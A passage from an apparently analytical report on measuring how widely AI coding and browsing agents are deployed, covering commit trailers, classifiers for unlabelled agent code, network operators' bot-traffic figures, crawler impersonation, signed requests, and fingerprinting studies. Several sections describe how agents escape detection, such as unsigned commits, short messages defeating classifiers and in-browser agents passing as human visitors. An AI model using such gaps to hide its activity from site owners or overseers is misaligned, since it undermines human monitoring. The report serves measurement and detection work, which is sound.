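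Even when it is measured perfectly, agents' share of the total can hide growth in their work if the total grows too. Between June and late November, Claude Code's marked pull requests rose about fourfold, from 455,000 to 1.9 million a week, while its share of the samples rose only from 13.2% to 16.9%. If both are right, the total number of pull requests more than tripled. GitHub's commits were also growing fast. According to Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026), GitHub's chief operating officer reported 275 million commits a week in April, after 1 billion in the whole of 2025. Agents that leave no mark lower the measured share, because their work is counted in these totals as human work.

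Conventional bots affect the total as well. Programs that update software dependencies opened 13.8% of the sampled pull requests in June and 7.4% in late November. Without them, the agents' share would fall slightly, from 20.2% in June to 19.2% in November, instead of rising slightly. Some figures include only bot activity in the total. Tianzhou (2026), in *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, reports that AI tools account for over 60% of pull request reviews by bot accounts, not of all reviews.

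### Rises and falls that come from labelling

Suppose one company's agent writes 4% of all commits without leaving a mark. If the company starts adding a trailer to commit messages by default and 80% of the agent's commits keep it, the measured share of agent-written commits rises by 3.2 percentage points as soon as users update, even though the agent is doing no more work.

Several tools changed how they label commits in early 2026, while the counts were climbing. Amplifying reports that Cursor signed almost no commits before February and about a million a month by spring. A reply in a Cursor forum thread, *Bug Report* (2026), confirms that Cursor adds a "Made-with: Cursor" trailer by default. Vaughan reports that Codex's trailer also dates from February. The VS Code default that falsely credited Copilot followed in April without a release note, according to It's FOSS.

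These changes don't explain the main rise in Nesbitt's series. Commits with Claude Code's co-author trailer went from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, and the repositories containing them from 39 to 190. Claude Code was already adding the trailer in 2025, when Khosravani and Mockus found it in hundreds of thousands of commits. Cursor's trailers rose from 1 to 48 over the same months, which could be entirely due to its new default. The false credits from VS Code can't have mattered much, because commits with Copilot's agent as author account for 4,613 of the 4,857 credits to Copilot that Nesbitt found over the year.

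Falls can be just as misleading. Amplifying lost its signal for Codex in November 2025, and Codex seemed to disappear until a replacement signal restored the series. In the latest data, weekly pull requests from Copilot's agent fell from 12,025 in late October 2026 to 170 four weeks later, and those from Jules, Google's coding agent, fell from 23,134 to 9. A change in the accounts or the search seems more likely than two companies' agents almost stopping within the same four weeks. The December edition describes Copilot's decline as real because it counts a bot's activity exactly, but an exact count of a mark can still miss some of an agent's work.

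Copilot's earlier, slower decline is more credible because Nesbitt independently found that commits by Copilot's agent in the critical repositories fell from 745 in March to 208 in July.

The commentary in Amplifying's reports needs checking as much as the counts do. The December edition describes Claude Code's rise from 18,800 to 1.9 million pull requests a week as "about a 20x climb in six months", but the rise was about 100x over nearly a year.

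### What a forecaster can use

The best evidence of growth comes from studies that repeat the same method on the same projects. In the first version of *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues found traces of coding agents in 15.85% to 22.60% of 129,134 projects at the end of October 2025. Their low estimate rose to 22.20% in late February, 26.46% in early April and 31.63% at the end of May. It grew by about 1.7 percentage points a month over the winter and about 3 a month in the spring.

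This series can hardly fall, because a project with one agent commit since January 2025 still counts even if it never uses an agent again. It shows agents spreading to more projects but not how much work they do in each. Nesbitt's series, which can fall, also rose, from 0.48% of commits in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The share of active repositories with a signal rose from 2.4% to 15.4%. Khosravani and Mockus found a similar rise in early 2026.

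All three counts depend heavily on Claude Code's trailer, so they are not fully independent. Agent files are a separate check, because developers add them whether or not the agent signs its commits. The share of established projects with agent files or a .gitignore entry for them rose from 12.08% in February to 14.70% in early April. Together with the repeated counts, this increase is good evidence that coding agent use grew quickly in early 2026.

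The pace since then is less certain. Nesbitt's monthly share stayed between 4.58% and 5.32% from March to July, while Amplifying's count of pull requests marked by Claude Code roughly quadrupled between June and November. The two sources cover different projects and mostly different months, so both could be right.

None of this shows that autonomous activity grew at the same rate. Nearly all the growth in Nesbitt's series came from people crediting an AI tool's assistance. Commits with an agent as the author were 0.40% of the total in August 2025 and 0.41% in July 2026, with a peak of 1.33% in between. These figures aren't a reliable measure of the trend in autonomy either, because almost all of those commits came from one product, Copilot's agent.

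The share of code written by agents is much harder to forecast than the direction in which it is moving. Nesbitt's 5.32% for July is roughly a minimum for commits to critical repositories, apart from any commits wrongly credited to agents. None of these counts sets a maximum or includes private repositories, so there is no series against which to check a forecast of the overall share. A forecaster could reasonably predict what Nesbitt's scanner would find in the same repositories a year later, which anyone could then check.

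## Inferring an agent from code that carries no label

The counts so far miss unlabelled agent work. A classifier could find some of it by style. To build one, researchers collect work whose author they know and describe each item with numbers called features, such as the length of the commit message or the number of files changed. An algorithm learns which combinations of features go with which author, and the researchers test it on items it has not seen. If agents have recognisable habits, the classifier should also detect their work when it has no trailer or bot account.

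### Choosing among five agents

Ghaleb (2026) tested this idea in *AgenTag* in August, after a simpler study in January. The January study described 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code using 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request and the code. Its classifier identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%.

F1 combines precision p and recall r into one number that is high only when both are high:

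F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

With several agents, researchers calculate F1 for each and average the results. If they weight the average by each agent's number of pull requests, the most common agent dominates it. Codex opened 64.9% of these pull requests, so a program that always answered "Codex" would have a weighted F1 of 51%.

In the January results, multi-line commit messages accounted for 67.5% of the feature importance in identifying Codex, and conditional statements in the code ("if this, do that") accounted for 27.2% in identifying Claude Code. Feature importance measures how much a feature helps to identify an agent, but not whether the agent has more or less of it. In August, Ghaleb found that Codex stands out for its short titles, descriptions and commit messages, with a median commit message length of 35 characters.

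Trailers had distorted the multi-line feature, because adding a trailer turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. In the raw text, 55% of Copilot's commit messages and 84% of Devin's had several lines. Once Ghaleb removed the trailers, the figures fell to 2% and 28%. The January classifier had therefore probably recognised Codex partly by its lack of a trailer, but in February 2026 Codex began adding trailers for users who enable them.

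For the August study, Ghaleb deleted trailers, links to the agents' websites, standard templates and the agents' own names, then trained a new classifier on the remaining text of the pull requests and commits. The table compares its F1 scores with and without those marks.

| Agent | Marks removed | Marks left in |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Copilot | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Devin | 87.8% | 94.5% |
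| Cursor | 73.9% | 83.2% |
| Claude Code | 44.6% | 71.7% |
| Weighted average | 94.7% | 97.3% |

Most of the agents have a style that is still recognizable after their names are removed. Claude Code is the exception, and its unmarked work matters most because so many people run it from their own accounts. AIDev identified all 458 of Claude Code's pull requests by the trailer, so a classifier that sees the trailer already has the label. The small number of examples also contributed to Claude Code's low score.

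Agents' styles also change over time. When Ghaleb trained on the earliest 70% of the pull requests and tested on the latest 30%, the score fell to 71% for Devin, 65% for Cursor and 43% for Claude Code. The pull requests spanned about seven months, ending in July 2025.

A classifier with five possible labels also has to assign one of them to work by a sixth agent. Ghaleb therefore tried a design that can reject unfamiliar work, leaving out one agent at a time during training, and it achieved an AUC of 0.84. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen item of the kind it is looking for above a randomly chosen item of the other kind, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At 0.84, the detector is good enough to suggest which pull requests to look at, but it would often be wrong about an individual one.

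### Adding human work

The January study included no human pull requests. Its classifier would have assigned any human pull request to an agent, giving it a false-positive rate of 100% as a test for agent activity. The 97.2% measures how well it tells agents apart when an agent is already known to have done the work.

In August Ghaleb added 6,618 human pull requests from AIDev, and the new classifier separated agents from humans with an F1 of 89%. Some of that score could have come from differences between the projects. When Ghaleb used only the 810 repositories that had both kinds of pull request, and tested on repositories the classifier had not seen, titles and descriptions alone still gave 81%.

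These tests used equal numbers of agent and human pull requests. If the classifier that scored 89% misclassifies both kinds equally often, its recall is 89% and its false-positive rate is 11%. About 30% of its flags would then be correct where agents open 5% of pull requests, and about 8% where they open 1%.

Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes were correct, though. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 of the "human" pull requests (5%). Of the "human" pull requests that the classifier rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's, 39% had such signs, even though the classifier had no access to them. This is good evidence that it had learned some real features of how agents write. It also means that the human examples in such datasets include agent work, which makes any false-positive rate measured on them too high.

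### Commits at their real frequency

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most demanding test so far in *Agent or Human?*. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories, removed the signatures, and trained detectors to distinguish five agents' commits from human ones. They tested the detectors on repositories not used in training and kept agents at their actual share of commits, 5.9%.

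The best detector weighted each word in the commit message and changed code by how distinctive it was, and had an AUC of 0.859. It found about 80,000 of the 160,000 commits by agents (49.7% recall) but also wrongly flagged about 160,000 by humans, for a precision of 33.2% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. Stricter flagging didn't help. Agents had made only 31.6% of the 1% of commits that a second detector, which used 32 numerical features, rated most suspicious.

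A stronger language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, didn't solve the problem either. Given 16 labelled examples and tested on a smaller sample, it had an AUC of 0.802, about the same as the detectors Horikawa and colleagues had trained for the task.

The length of the commit messages provided most of the signal, followed by the size of the changes. In a typical repository, the median commit message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans. The word-based detector had an AUC of 0.716 when it used only the changed code. Horikawa and colleagues also compared pairs of agent and human commits from the same repository, month and programming language, with messages and changes of similar size. The table shows the 32-feature detector's AUC on these pairs and on agents that were not in its training data.

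| Test | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| Commits of similar size | 0.543 | 0.692 |
| Agent absent from training | 0.702 | 0.706 |

For Claude Code, the detector mostly measures message length and change size. Anyone who asks for short commit messages would remove much of what it relies on, even without meaning to hide. Size is also an unreliable clue across pull requests and commits. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that human pull requests changed more lines and touched more files than agents' did, but in the commits Horikawa and colleagues collected, Claude Code's median change was 60 lines and the human median was 21.

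The result for unfamiliar agents is the most discouraging for early warning. The detector had a seemingly usable AUC of 0.702 for Claude Code, but the researchers could only choose the threshold for flagging a commit using the agents they knew. At that threshold, it flagged 0.5% of Claude Code's commits and about 0.4% of human commits, so a new agent could have become very popular without noticeably changing the number of flags.

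Performance also varied over time. A detector trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. AUC was lowest when fewer of Copilot's commits contained the standard lines from its pull requests. For Claude Code, the same detector's precision rose from 2.8% to 32% because the agent's share of the test commits rose from 0.3% to 10.8%, not because the detector improved. Its recall never exceeded 9.1% after training.

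Tests of this design also cannot show how well the detectors work on commits by people who switch signatures off. Horikawa and colleagues removed signatures from commits whose authors had left them in. People who switch signatures off may use agents differently, edit the results more, or write their own messages, and the detectors have never been given a confirmed example of their work.

### Detecting AI-written code

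Other researchers ignore the messages and examine the code itself to determine whether a language model wrote it. The best-known study is *Who is using AI to code?* by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025). To get pairs of human and AI code that did the same job, they took about 4,000 human-written Python functions (self-contained blocks of code), many from 2018, before capable coding models existed. One language model described each function in English, and another wrote a new function from the description. They then trained a classifier on the human and AI functions, using a model that represents code by its text and by how data moves through it.

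In the version published in *Science*, Daniotti et al. (2026) applied the classifier to 5 million GitHub functions and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions from US developers at the end of 2024. They report an AUC of 0.96 and an average true-positive rate of 0.95, with somewhat lower accuracy on code from newer models. They give no false-positive rate in their results section.

In the 2025 version, AI's share is 0% in 2020, as it should be, and rises sharply after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the classifier had often mistaken ordinary human code for AI code, the estimates for 2019 and 2020 would have been too high. This is some reassurance, but it doesn't show whether the classifier was still right about human code in 2024.

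Detectors have done much worse in tests on other data. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that seven detectors designed for ordinary AI-written text did poorly on code. In *Droid* (2025), Orel, Paul and colleagues assembled more than a million code samples, with output from 43 models, and found that existing detectors failed on languages and kinds of code outside their training data. Superficial style changes also defeated most of them, although training on a small number of such examples largely fixed that. *AICD Bench* (2026) reports the same weakness with unfamiliar data, and criticises most earlier evaluations for testing detectors only on material like their training set.

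The detector in *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two versions of a small language model, one tuned on AI-written code and the other on human code, and checks which one better predicts each piece of a file. On one outside collection, it found 14.5% of the files involving AI at a 1% false-positive rate. It found 94% after training on examples from that collection, but an analyst looking for unannounced agents has no such examples to train on.

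The same study has the best evidence on false alarms. Xu and colleagues ran the detector on 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, which they treated as human-written. It wrongly flagged 0.55% to 0.81% of them, depending on the version. When used to locate AI-written parts, it wrongly flagged 9% to 10% of short blocks and 17% of single lines. The rate also varied by programming language, reaching about ten times the average in the worst case.

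Finding AI code inside a mostly human file was much harder than recognising a file that AI had written from scratch. As with commits, much of the evidence was in what the model wrote for human readers, in this case the comments. At a 1% false-positive rate, one version of the detector found 47.1% of the files involving AI, but only 21.4% when Xu and colleagues removed the comments.

### AI-written code without an agent

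Even a perfect detector of AI-written code would not identify agents, because a developer can copy a function from a chatbot or accept a suggestion from an editor that completes lines as they type. In both cases a model wrote the code, but a person took every action. Most of the 29% that Daniotti and colleagues found must be of this kind, because their data end in December 2024. Horikawa and colleagues studied five agents in AIDev and date the first pull request by any of them to 24 December 2024. A few other agents, such as Aider, were already making commits, but in small numbers compared with the use of chatbots and completion tools.

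A detector can also miss an agent's activity, because an agent can rename files, update a list of dependencies or restore an old version of a function without writing any new code.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a case in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits had an agent's signature. The contributor replied that AI had only provided autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but a classifier that also labeled the code AI-generated would not show whether an agent had written it or a person had accepted thousands of suggestions.

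### Correcting for known errors

A detector that is often wrong about single items can still give a good estimate of a total. Daniotti and colleagues got theirs by correcting the flagged share for the detector's error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Suppose a detector with 90% recall flags 6% of functions. If its false-positive rate is 5%, the true share is 0.01 / 0.85, or 1.2%. If the rate is 3%, the true share is 0.03 / 0.87, or 3.4%. Lowering the assumed false-positive rate by two percentage points almost triples the estimate. The table repeats the calculation for other rates and for a detector that flags 30%.

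| False-positive rate | True share if 6% flagged | True share if 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 32.6% |
| 3% | 3.4% | 31.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 29.4% |
| 7% | −1.2% | 27.7% |

The negative figure is impossible, so the assumed false-positive rate must be too high or the assumed recall wrong. The same uncertainty hardly matters in the last column. The correction is therefore much better suited to a study like that of Daniotti and colleagues, who measured something already common, than to the early stage of a new activity.

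Measuring the false-positive rate precisely takes many examples of human-written code. Daniotti and colleagues held back a fifth of their training data for testing, which would include about 800 human-written functions. If the classifier had flagged 5% of those, the margin of error on the false-positive rate would have been about 1.5 percentage points. An error of that size would shift an estimate of 29% by little more than one point, but with an estimate of 1.2%, the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 3%.

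A larger test set reduces that margin but can't show whether the rate has changed since people wrote the test examples. Horikawa and colleagues found that commits they classed as human now have longer messages and more changed lines per file than those from before AI assistants. Their detector also separated agents more easily from the human commits of 2023 and 2024 (AUC 0.841) than from those of 2025 and 2026 (0.792). People may have started to write more like agents, or more of the recent "human" commits may be unmarked agent work. Either change would raise the flagged share, and the correction would treat the whole rise as agent activity.

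## What network operators' traffic figures measure

For most of the web, outsiders have only the traffic totals released by companies that relay or protect other people's websites. Cloudflare, a US company, publishes some of the most widely quoted totals on its Cloudflare Radar site. More than 20% of the web sits behind its network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. Requests to those sites reach Cloudflare first, so it can count, classify or block them.

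### Sorting the requests

Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* defines scores of 1 to 29 as "likely automated" and scores of 30 or more as "likely human". Fixed rules assign a score of 1 to requests that are almost certainly automated. A machine-learning model that Cloudflare trained on labelled examples produces most of the other scores. The published split between bots and people is therefore a classifier's output, and the definition doesn't include error rates.

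Many automated requests, such as those from tools that test a site's performance, have nothing to do with AI. The AI-related ones fall into four kinds.

| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawler | Copies pages in bulk to train models | OpenAI's GPTBot |
| Search crawler | Copies pages into an index for later answers | OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot |
| User fetcher | Opens a page because someone has just asked a chatbot something | OpenAI's ChatGPT-User |
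| Agent | Works in a browser, clicking and filling in forms | Meta's Muse |

Only the last two are relevant to agent deployment, and even then a fetch is weak evidence because it may be a single step in answering a question.

Companies group these kinds differently, so a rise in "agent traffic" can mean different things depending on which company reports it. When Cloudflare (2026) revised its controls in July, it put user fetchers and browser agents into one category named "Agent". DataDome, a security company, uses "AI agent" for all four kinds, while its competitor HUMAN Security reserves "agentic" for systems that operate pages.

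### Did agents overtake people?

On 3 June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the first time, and attributed this to fast-growing "agentic traffic". Automated systems accounted for 57.5% of requests for web content and people for 42.5%, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026). Prince had expected this in 2027. The argument is that a person shopping for a camera might open five pages, while an agent can open thousands. According to Wheatley's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026), Prince was referring to systems that search the web when somebody asks a chatbot a question, which are mostly user fetchers.

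The 57.5% covers only requests for HTML, the main file of a web page, as Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026) points out. Bots made 34.8% of requests of every type in June, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which took its figures from Radar. The likely reason for the difference is that a person's browser also requests the images, scripts and fonts on each page, which many bots skip. Together, the two figures imply that people generate about two and a half times as many requests per page as bots do:

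(65.2 / 42.5) / (34.8 / 57.5) ≈ 2.5

Bots probably made the majority of requests before June 2026, too. In 2025, according to a Cloudflare breakdown reported by PPC Land, people made 43.5% of HTML requests, bots unrelated to AI 47.9%, Googlebot 4.5% and other AI bots 4.2%. AI accounted for a small part of the automated share that year. Unless Cloudflare changed its method, the automated share rose by only about one percentage point between 2025 and June 2026. Thales, a French company that also sells security services, puts the crossover in 2023 based on its own data, according to Fortune (2026).

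Radar also divides AI crawler requests by purpose, mostly based on what the companies running the crawlers declare. The table gives the shares that TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) retrieved on 1 October.

| Declared purpose | September 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 37.48% | 52.66% | 43.98% |
| Mixed | 58.62% | 39.03% | 40.57% |
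| Search | 1.44% | 4.98% | 10.53% |
| User action | 2.14% | 2.56% | 3.11% |
| Undeclared | 0.32% | 0.77% | 1.81% |

In the month of Prince's announcement, about one in forty of these requests was a fetch for a user. The mixed category could include more of these fetches, but almost two thirds of it probably comes from Googlebot, which gathers pages for both search and AI. Weiss and colleagues at Cloudflare describe the same milestone as a threshold for "agent traffic", then report that 52% of crawler requests were for training and over 36% were mixed.

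The true share could be higher than 2.56%, though. In June, Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User, made 10.78% of all requests from verified bots (those whose identity Cloudflare has confirmed). That is still far from a majority, but it is much more than the user action category could contain, so Radar must either leave Claude-User out of the purpose data or classify it as something else.

DataDome's data don't suggest a surge in user fetching either. Requests from ChatGPT-User to its customers' sites fell by 6% between the first and second quarters of 2026, according to DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026).

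Declared agents and fetchers therefore didn't create the bot majority. Undeclared ones may have contributed, since a request can be classified as automated without appearing in any breakdown of verified bots, but no public data separates them from ordinary scrapers. The number of requests also doesn't show how many agents there are. If one task can trigger thousands of requests, a change in how agents search could double the traffic even if the number of agents stayed the same.

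### Sudden changes in the labels

TechnologyChecker first published a search share of 16.45% for August 2026. When it retrieved that month's data again on 1 October, the search share was 8.35%, and the training share had risen by the difference. Cloudflare had reclassified past requests for the second time in three months.

Other jumps also look like changes in classification. Claude-User went from less than 3.11% of verified-bot requests in May to 10.78% in June, which TechnologyChecker attributes to Cloudflare starting to recognise it as Anthropic's. On 24 September the bot share of all requests jumped from 37.60% to 39.58%. It rose on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and a real change in behaviour would be unlikely to reach all three countries so abruptly. Cloudflare gave no explanation.

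An early-warning system based on these series could have raised an alarm each time. Anyone using the series needs to save dated copies, because Radar replaces the old values. TechnologyChecker noticed the reclassification only by comparing new data with its earlier downloads.

Cloudflare's products may also affect the traffic it measures. Since 15 September, sites joining its network have blocked training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, according to Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026). Some bots may respond by visiting less often and others by retrying.

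### Counts from companies that sell protection

Cloudflare, DataDome and HUMAN Security all sell bot management, tools for detecting automated visitors and deciding which to admit, so they gain customers when site owners worry about agents. Slobodan Manić, a website consultant, makes this complaint about Cloudflare in Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare* (2026). The company's finance chief had just forecast that non-human traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years. Cloudflare both measures automated traffic and sells the tools to control it, or in Manić's words, "they now own both the meter and the valve". This is a reason to check what was counted in each headline figure, but it doesn't mean the figures are false.

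DataDome reported that AI agent traffic to the sites of more than 400 business customers grew by 41.5% in the third quarter of 2026, to nearly 25 billion requests. Two Meta crawlers made 12.4 billion of these requests, or 49.7% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*). One collects training data, and the other indexes pages for Meta's AI search. The same crawlers made about 9.1 billion requests in the second quarter, so they accounted for roughly 45% of the growth.

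A narrower and more useful category in the same report is traffic from "agentic browsers", which operate pages as a person would. This traffic rose from 12.5 million requests in August to 58.2 million in September. Muse, Meta's personal agent, became fully available on 22 September and accounted for a third of that month's total. Excluding Muse, the traffic still tripled. In a sample of Muse's requests, 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Their volume rose and fell over the day as people's activity does, unlike that of a scheduled crawl.

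This growth hardly affects the headline traffic total. The 58.2 million requests are about 0.7% of an average month's AI traffic on DataDome's network. In its first 12 days of full availability, Muse made 29.1 million requests, or about 0.9% of the AI traffic DataDome normally sees in that time. A smaller unannounced fleet would have no visible effect on the total, since even a public launch by one of the world's largest technology companies barely changed it.

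HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers, scrapers that collect current information for AI products, and agents that navigate pages and complete forms. Agent traffic grew by 7,851% over the year, or about eightyfold, but it started from a low base and was still only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Product and search pages received 77% of agent traffic, and checkout pages received 2.3%.

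| Company | Sites covered | What the headline counts | Headline figure | Share from agents that operate pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | More than 20% of the web | Automated share of HTML requests | 57.5%, June 2026 | Not published separately |
| DataDome | Over 400 business customers | Requests from AI crawlers, fetchers and agents | Up 41.5%, third quarter of 2026 | About 0.7% in September |
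| HUMAN Security | Some of its customers | Traffic from AI crawlers, scrapers and agents | Up 187%, January to December 2025 | 1.7% in December |

The last column is more relevant to agent deployment than the headlines, but it doesn't measure agents' share of all web traffic. Over 95% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN Security's data went to retail, media and travel sites, so an agent that mostly read software documentation would hardly appear in it.

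DataDome also proposes using requests made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI systems to outside tools, as an earlier signal. These requests were negligible until late April 2026 and then reached peaks of nearly 500,000 a day. Four types of request, which open a connection or list what the service offers, each made up about a fifth of the total, which suggests that most clients did little beyond these steps. A rise in MCP requests might come before a rise in agents' actions, but DataDome has not yet shown that it does.

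### Checking a visitor's name

To assign a request to a company, an operator first reads the user-agent string, the name that the visiting software sends with the request. This string is easy to forge. HUMAN Security examined two weeks of traffic from 2025 that used the names of 16 well-known AI crawlers and scrapers, and found that 5.7% of it was fake.

In August 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard showed about 3,000 requests from AI crawlers to Manić's website in 24 hours. The largest group, 1,510 requests, carried the name CCBot, the crawler run by Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive. ChatGPT-User was next with 375. Manić exported the list of requested pages and found that nearly all of the hundred most common were files in which careless site owners leave passwords and access keys. Almost none of the requests were for articles.

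Manić concluded that a credential scanner, a program that searches sites for exposed passwords, was using Common Crawl's name. The dashboard had counted the scanner's visits as AI crawler traffic, and they did not appear in the site's security log. Manić couldn't prove the impersonation because proof required the visitor's network address, which the site's Cloudflare plan did not include.

Several AI companies publish the address ranges that their crawlers use, with a separate list for each crawler. A site owner can check a visitor's address against the list for the crawler named in its user-agent string. GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, did this for six AI crawler names that appeared together between 28 July and 23 August. Traffic using those names came from 824 addresses, none of which was on the lists of the four companies concerned. The fake ClaudeBot copied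 Anthropic's user-agent string exactly, so a site owner could not have identified it as fake from the string alone.

Address lists also have weaknesses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, note that an agent on rented servers uses the cloud company's addresses, which give a site little proof of who is renting them. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may carry a bad reputation from a previous owner.

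### Signed requests

Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, propose a stronger check. Their draft standard, known as Web Bot Auth, uses a pair of cryptographic keys. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it. The process has four steps:

1. The company providing the agent keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address.
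2. For each request, the agent's software signs the name of the site it is visiting, the web address of the public key, and the times when the signature begins and expires.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy.
4. The site checks the signature against the key and confirms that it has not expired.

In the draft's example, the signature lasts 11,111 seconds, or about three hours. The recommended maximum is 24 hours, because someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it on the same site until the signature expires.

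A valid signature links the request to the web address where the key is published. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, and an agent's provider can abandon one address and set up another. Other proposals would instead tie identifiers to an accountable operator. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) observes that an ordinary script can also use an agent's authenticated identity, so a signature does not show that an AI model chose the action.

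Some large companies already use the method. OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon's service for running agents signs by default, according to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which deliver traffic for other websites, verify the signatures. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes the company's use as experimental. Google signs only some requests from its Google-Agent and advises sites to keep checking names and addresses.

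Lumar still considers signing agent requests niche on the open web, and the standards body's working group adopted its first draft only in September 2026. There seems to be no published figure for the share of agent requests that are signed. Such a figure would describe companies that want sites to recognise their agents, so it would be a poor guide to unannounced deployment.

### Agents that pass for people

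Muse is unusually easy to count because it runs in data centres. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of its requests came from cloud or similar infrastructure. An agent that works inside a user's own browser sends requests from that person's home or office IP address, with the browser's usual user agent, and may use the person's existing logins. It can look like the person to the website, and Cloudflare may well score it as human.

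The usual name-based controls miss agents that use a regular browser without a bot's name, as Pogorelec notes. A browser's name is also little help in identifying human visitors, because in June 78.6% of bot requests on Cloudflare's network listed Chrome as the browser, compared with 68.3% of human requests. Some agent activity can still be measured, as DataDome's figures for Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, show. Researchers have also tried to recognise undeclared agents from their behaviour on a page.

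Outsiders can't correct these errors because they have only the aggregates. Anyone can retrieve Radar's totals for free through a public interface, and *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for how agents should access websites, takes its crawler figures from Radar. But a researcher who suspects that an unannounced fleet of agents caused a rise in the automated share of traffic can't look up which addresses sent the extra requests or which pages they opened.

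## Experiments that try to recognise agents visiting a website

A website's owner can see in detail what each visitor did, which traffic totals don't show. Several research groups have used this detail to test whether a site can recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. In controlled studies, some groups sent out their own agents and checked whether a classifier could tell the visitors apart. Others set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers, and waited for other people's agents to find them.

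### What a site can record about a visitor

A website's first evidence about a visitor comes from the connection, before any page loads. The visitor's network address shows whose network it is using, and so whether it probably comes from a data centre or a home. The visitor's software and the server also have to agree on how to encrypt their traffic. To start, the software sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference, along with some optional features. Chrome, Firefox and simple download tools send different lists. A site can condense each list into a short code and compare it with the codes of known software.

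Every request a browser sends carries headers, short lines that give details such as the browser's name, version and preferred language. Once the page has loaded, its scripts can also read the screen size, the number of processor cores, the installed fonts and whether the page may send notifications, among other details. Few of these values are unusual on their own, but the combination often is. Contradictions are also informative, such as a version number in the headers that differs from the one the browser gives the page's scripts.

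The last kind of evidence is behaviour. Scripts can log every click, scroll, key press and pointer movement to the nearest millisecond. Agents behave differently from one another depending on how they perceive pages. An agent that works from screenshots has to move the pointer to a button and click it, while one that reads the page's code may fill in a form without pressing a key.

### Six agents on ten test sites

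In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise agents by their connection and browser, but not their behaviour. They built ten small websites, nine of which had defences against bots, and told six agents to visit each site and post a message. ChatGPT's agent and Skyvern ran on their companies' servers. Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and Crawl4AI ran on the researchers' laptops, and Browser Use ran in both places. The researchers also sent download tools and scripted browsers, which follow fixed instructions without a language model. They collected 1,383 usable visits in January and February 2026.

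Some agents got past every defence but were still recognisable. Leaving out the download tools, the researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the visits and tested it on the other 20%. It correctly identified the tool, or a human, 99.3% of the time on average over ten random splits.

Agents on company servers were the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT's agent, which also signs its requests, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and no other visitor sent the same encryption list. Agents on the laptops were harder to recognise because they had the same network address as the researchers' own browsers. They often sent the same encryption list too, because they used the same version of Chrome. Only the details reported by the browser reliably distinguished the agents from the researchers. Settings meant to make an agent look less automated often made it easier to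 recognise, because they introduced contradictions.

The only human visitors were the researchers, who made 40 visits from the two laptops that also ran the local agents. Sharing the laptops was a sensible control because the classifier could not use hardware to tell these agents from people. But some of the recorded details, such as the window size and the amount of stored data, could reflect how the researchers set up each run. Forty visits are also too few to measure the false-positive rate precisely. Even if the classifier had classified them all correctly, the 95% interval for that rate would extend to about 9%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the visits came from a few people on two machines.

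Every agent in the labelled test data was also in the training data. Fayolle and colleagues also applied the classifier to about three months of uninvited traffic to the same sites and found no clear match with any of the six agents. This is mildly reassuring, because the classifier didn't mistake ordinary crawlers for agents. But the sites had random addresses and weren't advertised, so agents had little reason to visit. Most visitors also ran no scripts, so the classifier lacked the browser details it depended on most.

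### Adding behaviour and recruited visitors

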